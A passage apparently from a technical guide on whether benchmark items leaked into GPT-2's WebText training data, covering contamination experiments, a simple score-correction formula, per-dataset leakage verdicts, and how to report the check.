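| Winograd Schema Challenge | BERT | 79.2% of 53 | 69.5% of 220 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | RoBERTa | 91.7% of 252 | 85.7% of 21 |
| DPR, similar problems written by students | BERT | 86.9% of 246 | 83.9% of 318 |
| DPR | RoBERTa | 94.1% of 306 | 91.8% of 258 |
| WinoGrande, a larger and harder set | BERT | 59.1% of 220 | 53.7% of 1,047 |
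| WinoGrande | RoBERTa | 55.8% of 317 | 50.6% of 950 |

Emami and colleagues mark all six differences as statistically significant. An ordinary chi-squared test on the published counts doesn't support that, since the smallest p-value is about 0.11. Still, both models did better on the overlapping problems in all three test sets, which is unlikely to be chance. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that the overlapping problems may be easier for some reason other than the similar sentences. People often write about things too heavy to lift, so a model may learn the relationship from many sentences that the search would never match.

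Exact copies seemed to help less than similar sentences. RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on the 236 Winograd problems with a score above 35 than on the other 37. A sensible explanation is that a copy of the problem still has the ambiguous "he", whereas "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" makes clear who was heavy. But the evidence is weak. One answer among those 37 problems changes accuracy by 2.7 points, and BERT did 28.9 points better on the six problems above the same cut-off. Emami and colleagues also say that 26 of 29 such problems were exact copies, but 29 matches neither RoBERTa's 236 problems nor BERT's six.

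RoBERTa's figures are a poor guide to GPT-2, even though RoBERTa's corpus included OpenWebText. The corpus also included web stories that Trinh and Le had chosen for their similarity to Winograd problems. The search covered WNLI as well, an additional RoBERTa training set built from Winograd schemas. Either the stories or WNLI could explain why 252 of the 273 problems had a match, while OpenAI found only 10 schemata that shared an 8-gram with WebText.

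Emami and colleagues responded to the overlap by building a new test, KnowRef-60K, from Reddit comments. On this test, BERT scored 2.2 points higher on overlapping problems and RoBERTa scored 0.7 points lower. Reddit comments also suit GPT-2 because WebText left out their text.

### Planting test items in GPT-2's training data

Planting a leak lets researchers compare scores on the same items with and without it, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Jiang and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 small's design on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile, with each test set added once. One version of the corpus had only the test's texts, and another also had the prompts and answers. They trained each model three times and averaged the scores.

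| Test | No leak | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film review sentences (accuracy) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions (accuracy) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail*, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. On SQuAD and the summaries, leaking the answers along with the text raised scores clearly more than leaking the text alone.

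The other two rows are less informative because the models could hardly do the tasks. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%. On SST-2, a model that always answered "positive" would score 55.8%, more than any of the three. The apparent gain from text alone may just come from the model answering "positive" more often.

Jiang and colleagues then repeated the planted items up to 20 times. Scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, began to fall at around ten copies, and in some cases ended below the score with no leak. ROUGE kept rising. The fall may be specific to this small corpus, since larger experiments found steady gains up to and beyond 144 copies. For a model the size of GPT-2 large, trained on 19.8 billion tokens, planting 60 copies in the training data raised ROUGE-1 from 27.5 to 28.4 and MMLU from 22.9% to 23.9%.

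Palavalli and colleagues tested whether a model gains from seeing the test items themselves or just from practice at that kind of task. They continued pretraining OpenAI's GPT-2 large on a test set mixed with WebText samples, then fine-tuned it on separate practice items. For comparison, they repeated the process with the test set replaced by an equal number of similar items that weren't in it. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one for SQuAD and the Children's Book Test (CBT).

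| Material in the continued pretraining | SQuAD, test items | SQuAD, similar items | CBT, test items | CBT, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete items | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Complete items, scattered among WebText pages | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 42.9 |
| Question and answer without the passage | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Answers written by GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
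| Wrong options added (SQuAD) or removed (CBT) | 48.1 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Passage with extra text added | 53.6 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

With fine-tuning alone, the model scored 41.8 on SQuAD and 19.4 on CBT. Complete SQuAD items raised the score by 11.6 points, but similar items raised it by 10.7, so only about 1 point came from having seen the test. On CBT, real items raised the score about 8 points more than similar ones. On three summarisation tests, leaked and similar items had nearly the same effect. SQuAD items with answers written by GPT-3.5 raised the score almost as much as the originals.

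These gains are probably larger than a leak in WebText would produce. Palavalli and colleagues added the items at the end of pretraining, when a model has no time to forget them, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the results. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-2 had already been trained on some of the items in WebText, which would make the measured gains too small.

Researchers can also remove overlapping documents and train again. Idahl and colleagues trained models with and without n-gram decontamination of their source text and ruled out leakage as the reason for their higher scores. This method depends on how accurately the search identifies leaked text. When Jiang and colleagues removed between 3% and more than 20% of their tokens as "contaminated", scores changed in no consistent direction, which suggests that many of the removed documents were harmless.

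### Copies, model size and length of training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, ran the experiment that is easiest to apply to GPT-2. They trained models of nearly the same four sizes as GPT-2 on educational web pages, to which they added questions from seven benchmarks with the correct answers. They divided the questions into groups, inserted each group a different number of times, and left out 10,000 questions. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal.

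| Parameters | Accuracy, no copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

By one estimate, a single copy could raise a model's score on the leaked questions by up to about 3 points. More clean training data shrinks the effect. At twice the usual amount of data, 12 copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage on those questions, but at 15 times the usual amount there was no measurable advantage.

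GPT-2 went through WebText about 12 times, but Wei and colleagues found that copies have less effect in a larger corpus, so the 12-copy column overstates the effect for GPT-2, which had a longer training run. Twelve exposures in GPT-2's 114 billion training tokens come to roughly 0.1 per billion. Four copies in the roughly 32 billion tokens used to train the 1.6-billion-parameter model come to a similar rate, and they raised its accuracy by about 15 points. A reasonable guess for GPT-2 XL is therefore 15 points per leaked item, if the page had the question and answer in the test's own format.

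For GPT-2 small, the gain should be close to zero. The smallest model that saw 12 copies in about 37 billion tokens had no measurable advantage, even though it saw copies at three times GPT-2's rate. Both estimates could be too low, because Bordt and colleagues found that models forget because they see new text, and GPT-2 saw none after its first pass through WebText.

Even when leaks are planted, differences in difficulty between groups of questions can affect the results. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and reports that questions with 144 copies kept a small advantage through long training. Its authors suspect that those questions were easier than the others.

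Longer answers take far more copies to memorise. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that need a written solution. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them nearly to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought the scores back to almost zero, which shows that the models had memorised the solutions rather than learned how to solve the problems.

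A leak can lower a score if the test looks different from the leaked text. Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande problems in the training data of their Hubble models in two formats, as complete sentences and as multiple-choice questions. Models tested in the format they hadn't seen did worse on the leaked problems than on new ones. They also did worse on the twins of leaked problems, in which a changed word reverses the answer. A model that has memorised one half of a Winograd pair may therefore get the other half wrong, and the average over both would hide part of the leak.

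### A simple correction

These experiments supply the numbers for a rough correction. Suppose a share s of the test items leaked, and the leak raised the average score on those items by g points. Let C be the average on the clean items and U the average that the leaked items would have had without the leak. Then

reported score = (1 − s) × C + s × (U + g)

score without the leak = (1 − s) × C + s × U

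Subtracting the second line from the first gives

inflation = s × g

If 5% of a test's items leaked and GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those items rose by 15 points, its overall score would be 0.75 points too high. At that rate, about 7% of the test would have to leak to raise the score by one point.

The share s is a share of the test, not of the training corpus, so changing it after training doesn't show what a larger leak would have done. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes changing s from enlarging the leak in an experiment with 200 planted SQuAD questions and 200 held-out ones. A researcher can change s by mixing the two groups in any proportion, but planting more questions during training could also change g.

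When no planted-leak experiment fits, the usual substitute for g is the difference in score between the overlapping items and the rest. For BERT on the Winograd Schema Challenge, s is 53/273, or 19.4%, and the difference is 9.7 points, so the inflation is 0.194 × 9.7 = 1.9 points. Subtracting it from the reported 71.4% gives 69.5%. This is BERT's score on the 220 problems without a match, because this correction is equivalent to dropping the overlapping items.

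For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives 0.923 × 6.0 = 5.5 points, but the result depends on 21 problems, of which RoBERTa got 18 right. One more correct answer among them would have cut the correction to about 1 point.

The substitute for g also assumes that the overlapping items would have been as hard as the rest without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that this assumption can fail badly. They used pairs of Hubble models, one with planted test items and one without, so they knew the true score. They drew many tests of 500 MMLU questions, each with 30% leaked.

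| Leaked questions | Typical error in the reported score | Typical error after giving less weight to suspected leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 points | 22.3 points |

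The model would have answered the easy questions correctly anyway, so the leak added almost nothing to the score, and discounting those questions made the estimate worse. On the hard questions, the leak changed nearly every answer from wrong to right. Discounting them helped only a little, because the remaining test was easier than the original. The study's best results usually came from also using a second language model to predict what the first would have answered without the leak.

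The study recommends that developers plant some test items in the training data at known rates, so they can later measure how much their model memorised. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-2. A researcher can still calculate the correction with a low and a high value of g, and can trust a conclusion that holds for both.

For perplexity, leakage lowers the mean surprisal by s × g bits, where s is the share of leaked tokens and g is the number of bits the model saves on each. If 2% of the tokens leaked and the model saved 2 bits on each, the mean surprisal is 0.04 bits too low, and a reported perplexity of 20 should be 20 × 2^0.04, or about 20.6. Perplexity is more sensitive to small leaks than accuracy is. In the MATH experiment, a single copy of the test set made the problems measurably more predictable, although the models still couldn't solve them.

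## Verdicts for common linguistic and reasoning test sets

The quickest check for leakage is looking up when a dataset came out, which takes a minute. Searching a substitute corpus takes a day or so, and planting test items in a new training run takes far longer. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because they settle whether there was leakage for many test sets.

### The checks in order

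1. Find out when the items first went online in their exact wording. Items that appeared after 14 February 2019 can't be in WebText, and items from 2018 or early 2019 very probably aren't.
2. Find the source text, date it as well, and work out whether it gives away the answers, as a novel does for a test that asks for the next word. If people or a script made up the items from scratch, there is no source text.
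3. Work out whether OpenAI could have collected the text. OpenAI removed Wikipedia, and its software probably couldn't read PDFs or fill in search forms. For other pages, look for a Reddit post from before 2018 that links to them.
4. Search OpenWebText for whole sentences if the items are short and for 8-grams if they are longer, and read the matches.
5. Estimate what a leak could be worth by multiplying the share of leaked items by the gain on each.

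If a model gets 85% of the clean items right, memorization can raise its accuracy on leaked items of the same difficulty by at most 15 points. If 2% of the test leaked, that adds at most 0.3 points to the overall score.

A search can also correct the first step. If it finds an item that should be too new for WebText, the wording is probably older than the dataset.

Each test set gets one of four verdicts. "Ruled out" means the text first went online too late to be in WebText. "Unlikely" means the text is old enough, or nearly so, but there is a specific reason to think OpenAI didn't collect it. "Possible" means there is no such reason. "Shown" means someone with access to WebText found the text there. Even a good match in OpenWebText supports only "possible", because OpenAI may not have collected the same page.

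### Agreement sentences from Wikipedia

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the closer noun "cabinet". A noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and kept 90% of them for testing. A language model gets an item right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

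The original sentence contains the correct verb, so any page that includes the sentence also includes the answer. This matters for comparisons between GPT-2 and Google's BERT. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (Wick, Silverstein and colleagues, 2020) points out that BERT had seen the test sentences because its training data included Wikipedia. GPT-2 could have seen only those that someone had copied to another site.

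BERT does far better on the test. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, reported 96% to 97% accuracy regardless of how many attractors the sentence had. The table compares error rates from that study, Wick and colleagues, and Wolf (2019), *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*. Wolf also tested the first GPT, which OpenAI trained only on books.

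| Model | Wikipedia in training data | 1 attractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, given the whole sentence | Yes | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| BERT Base, given only the words before the verb | Yes | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| First GPT | No | 18% | 24% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small | Removed | 14.8% | 21.1% | 24.9% | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the set's training sentences | Only those sentences | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

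These numbers aren't strictly comparable. Goldberg and Wolf left out sentences whose verb was "is" or "are", and Wick and colleagues used a version of the data that replaced rare words with grammatical labels, which probably made the test harder for GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

Still, leakage probably explains little of BERT's lead. When Wolf hid the words after the verb, BERT Base did no better than the first GPT on sentences with one attractor. If BERT had memorised the sentences, their openings should often have been enough to recall the verb. This result is not conclusive, since Google hadn't trained BERT on sentences that stop in the middle. The last row is stronger evidence. After fine-tuning on other sentences from the same set, GPT-2 small made about as few errors as BERT, so a model can reach that level without having seen the test sentences. The split was random, though, so some training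 and test sentences may come from the same article.

Goldberg used a different control, nonsense sentences that other researchers had made by replacing the content words of real sentences with random ones. BERT Base got 83% of 383 such pairs right. Goldberg took this, together with results on hand-built sentences, to rule out memorised Wikipedia text as the explanation. The nonsense result shows that BERT can handle agreement in sentences it has never seen, but not how much memory contributed to the 97%, because nonsense is harder to process for other reasons too.

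The leak is almost certainly small for GPT-2, judging by the low overlap that Radford and colleagues found for two test sets of Wikipedia articles. If 3% of the three-attractor sentences had leaked and GPT-2 small got them all right from memory, its accuracy on that group would be about 0.7 points too high. The risk is greater in small subgroups. Wick and colleagues counted only 161 test sentences with five attractors, so one leaked sentence could shift accuracy on them by 0.6 points.

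### Sentences from templates

Many newer grammar tests use sentences that a script generates. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Linguists wrote a template for each set, and the script filled it with words from a list of more than 3,000. Human raters agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time.

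BLiMP came out in December 2019, too late for its items to have leaked into WebText, and they have no source text. A few of the sentences may be on the web by coincidence, since some are short and ordinary, though others are as odd as "Sam ran around some glaciers". But this can't matter much, because GPT-2 got 81.5% of the pairs right. Even if 1% of the correct sentences happened to be in WebText, its score would be at most 0.2 points too high. Leakage also can't explain why its scores on different types of grammar rule ranged from 99.6% on pronouns like "themselves" to 70.6% on questions such as "Which bikes is John fixing?"

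Goldberg's nonsense sentences and the hand-built ones, which also came from templates, date from 2018, after the last Reddit links in WebText but before OpenAI announced GPT-2. A leak is therefore unlikely but not impossible.

CoLA contains about 10,000 example sentences from linguistics papers and books, so its wording is much older than the dataset. Linguists reuse such examples in blog posts and online course notes, so some of CoLA's sentences may well be in WebText, along with any asterisks marking them as unacceptable.

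### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers to an interpretation that a later word shows to be wrong. The most famous example is Thomas Bever's "The horse raced past the barn fell", from 1970. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", then see that someone raced the horse past the barn. Psycholinguists compare a model's surprisal at "fell" with its surprisal at the same word in a clearer version, such as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell".

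Textbooks, articles and blog posts have quoted Bever's sentence for decades, so it could easily be in WebText. At seven words, it is too short for an 8-gram search, but searching OpenWebText for "raced past the barn fell" would find it and its variants.

If GPT-2 has memorised Bever's "The horse raced past the barn fell", its surprisal at "fell" will be lower and the garden-path effect will look smaller than it should. One sentence can matter because these tests are small. *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) uses 83 garden-path sentences, 20 of which have the same structure as Bever's, including "The horses raced past the barn fell into a ditch". If memorisation lowered the surprisal at "fell" by 8 bits in that sentence alone, the average over the 20 would drop by 0.4 bits. Rerunning the analysis without that sentence is easy.

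Most of the other sentences probably didn't leak. Jurayj and colleagues took their items from earlier studies, several of which date from 2003 to 2007. Journals publish such lists mainly in PDFs, and few people quote the less famous examples.

Newer sentences avoid the problem. Yoshida and colleagues used a set from 2024 with 24 pairs for each of three structures, including "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". These sentences can't be in GPT-2's training data unless the set's makers reused older ones. The study that introduced the set found that surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the extra time people needed to read the difficult part. Since the items are new, memorisation is a poor explanation for that shortfall.

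### Reasoning tests

The simplest cases are WinoGrande, released in July 2019, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems released in October 2021. People wrote the items for these datasets, so there is no older source text, and leakage is ruled out for both. The similar sentences that Emami and colleagues found for WinoGrande are not leaked items.

HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right ending for a short description, came out in May 2019, too late for its items to be in WebText, though its source text could be. Many of the descriptions come from WikiHow, a how-to site, and the right ending is the guide's real next sentence or two. A WikiHow page from 2015 could therefore contain an answer. Kim and colleagues' search suggests that this is rare, since their figure, scaled up to all of OpenWebText, is at most about 0.16% of the items.

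ARC, a set of science questions from US school exams, came out in March 2018, but the questions are older. Schools and teachers post old exams online, so individual questions could be in WebText, although this is less likely for the many exams posted as PDFs. Kim and colleagues found almost no matches for ARC questions in their sample of OpenWebText.

MMLU dates from 2020, but its makers gathered the questions from exams and practice tests on the web, so a leak is more plausible for it than for the other four sets. Kim and colleagues' search suggests that at most 4.6% of the items leaked. Even if that many did, and leakage raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on them by 15 percentage points, its overall score would be only about 0.7 points too high.

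Public lists of leaked datasets can be misleading about WebText. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, compiled 566 reports on 91 datasets. According to the reports, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU appear in Common Crawl, and GSM8K appears in Proof-Pile-2, a corpus of mathematical text. None of these reports concerns WebText. People have been copying the datasets onto web pages since their release, and Common Crawl has kept collecting pages. Sainz and colleagues count any overlap above 0% as contamination, so an entry may reflect only a handful of items.

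It is safer to take a dataset's date from its own documentation. In the same report, the reference beside WinoGrande is to the 2012 paper on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, so anyone who used it to date WinoGrande would wrongly conclude that the dataset could have been in WebText.

### The New York Times Annotated Corpus

This corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1987 and 2007. Researchers need a licence for it, but the articles are also on the newspaper's website.

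Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, used the corpus to study whether words become easier to predict as a document goes on. Because GPT-2 might have trained on some of the articles, they added a second corpus, drawn from 270,996 news articles written after 2018, and kept the older articles for comparison.

GPT-2's surprisal kept falling through the *Times* articles, while on the newer articles it fell sharply, rose again and levelled off. Leakage is probably not the main reason for this difference. It could contribute, since a model that has memorised an article may predict the rest of it well after a few sentences. But surprisal fell through the *Times* articles for all four sizes of GPT-2, and the small model memorises very little. The two corpora also differ in style and subject, and the newer one mentions people and events that could not have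 appeared in GPT-2's training data.

Based on the newspaper's entries in OpenAI's list of domains, at most 18% of the corpus could have entered WebText from the newspaper's own site. The real share must be far lower, because Reddit started in 2005 and its users mostly post current news. If 2% of the articles leaked and this lowered GPT-2 XL's surprisal on them by one bit per word, the mean surprisal would be 0.02 bits per word too low, a difference hardly visible in a graph.

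### The verdicts

The table gives separate verdicts for the test items and for the text they came from. "Same text" means the items are pieces of the source.

| Test set | Items | Source text | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement sentences (Linzen and colleagues) | Unlikely | Same text | OpenAI removed Wikipedia, but other sites copy some of its sentences |
| Nonsense and template agreement sentences | Unlikely | None | They came out in 2018, after the last Reddit links |
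| BLiMP | Ruled out | None | A script generated the sentences, and they came out in December 2019 |
| CoLA | Possible | Same text | The examples come from older linguistics papers and books |
| Famous garden-path sentences | Possible | None | Many web pages quote them |
| Other garden-path sentences from before 2018 | Unlikely | None | Mostly in PDFs of journal articles |
| WinoGrande | Ruled out | None | New sentences from July 2019 |
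| GSM8K | Ruled out | None | New problems from October 2021 |
| HellaSwag | Ruled out | Possible | WikiHow pages can contain the right endings |
| ARC | Possible | Same text | The exam questions are older than the dataset |
| MMLU | Possible | Same text | The questions were already on the web |
| *New York Times* Annotated Corpus | Possible | Same text | Reddit users often link to the newspaper |
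| Children's Book Test | Shown | Same text | OpenAI found *The Jungle Book* in WebText |
| LAMBADA | Shown | Same text | About 1 passage in 200 overlapped heavily |
| CoQA | Unlikely | Shown | The questions date from 2018, but WebText has about 15% of the news documents |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Shown | None | Eight schemata had real matches, one with its answer |
| IMDB reviews | Possible | Same text | Some reviews are in a corpus made from OpenWebText's addresses |
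| Provo reading passages | Possible | Same text | OpenWebText contains some whole passages |
| Penn Treebank | Possible | Same text | Public copies exist, but few people link to market news from 1989 |
| DreamBank | Unlikely | Same text | Readers have to fill in a search form to see the reports |

A verdict of "shown" or "possible" means that the researcher should search for the test items, remove the matches and report how the result changed. The test can still be usable, as with LAMBADA, where the correction to the score was tiny.

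### Other models with GPT-2 in the name

These verdicts hold only for the four sets of weights that OpenAI trained, which Hugging Face hosts as gpt2, gpt2-medium, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl.

DistilGPT2 is a smaller model that Hugging Face trained on OpenWebText to imitate GPT-2 small. Facts about WebText apply to it only indirectly, through GPT-2 small. OpenWebText's builders don't mention removing Wikipedia, so DistilGPT2 may have trained directly on some of the agreement sentences. They also downloaded their pages after OpenAI's announcement, so the latest possible date for a leak is later in 2019.

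The difference is far greater for models that use GPT-2's design but were trained on FineWeb, a corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Its pages date from 2013 into the 2020s, so it could contain copies of BLiMP, WinoGrande and GSM8K. None of the "ruled out" verdicts apply to such a model, and the researcher has to search its training corpus.

Fine-tuning also adds training data. Wick and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 121,500 agreement sentences, and Verma and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 *Times* articles. Both groups tested the model on other sentences or articles from the same collection, so the split between training and test text mattered more than WebText did. Yoshida and colleagues split their data more strictly when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences. Their training and test pairs shared neither the verbs that cause the ambiguity nor the words at which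 they measured the effect.

### How to report the check

A paper can report the check in a single sentence. For an invented study with 400 of the agreement sentences, it might read:

We tested OpenAI's original GPT-2 XL weights on 400 sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took from Wikipedia, which OpenAI removed from WebText. We searched OpenWebText for runs of eight words shared with these sentences, ignoring case and punctuation, and found matches for six of them. Accuracy is 84.3% on all 400 sentences and 84.0% without those six.

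The sentence gives the weights, the age and source of the items, the corpus, the matching rule and the effect on the score. If the search finds nothing, the sentence can end with an upper limit on that effect instead, such as "a leak of 2% of the sentences would raise accuracy by at most 0.3 points". "GPT-2 did not train on this dataset" is too strong a claim when the items or their source text predate 2018.

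It also helps to publish the list of matches, as Oh and colleagues did, so that others don't have to repeat the search.
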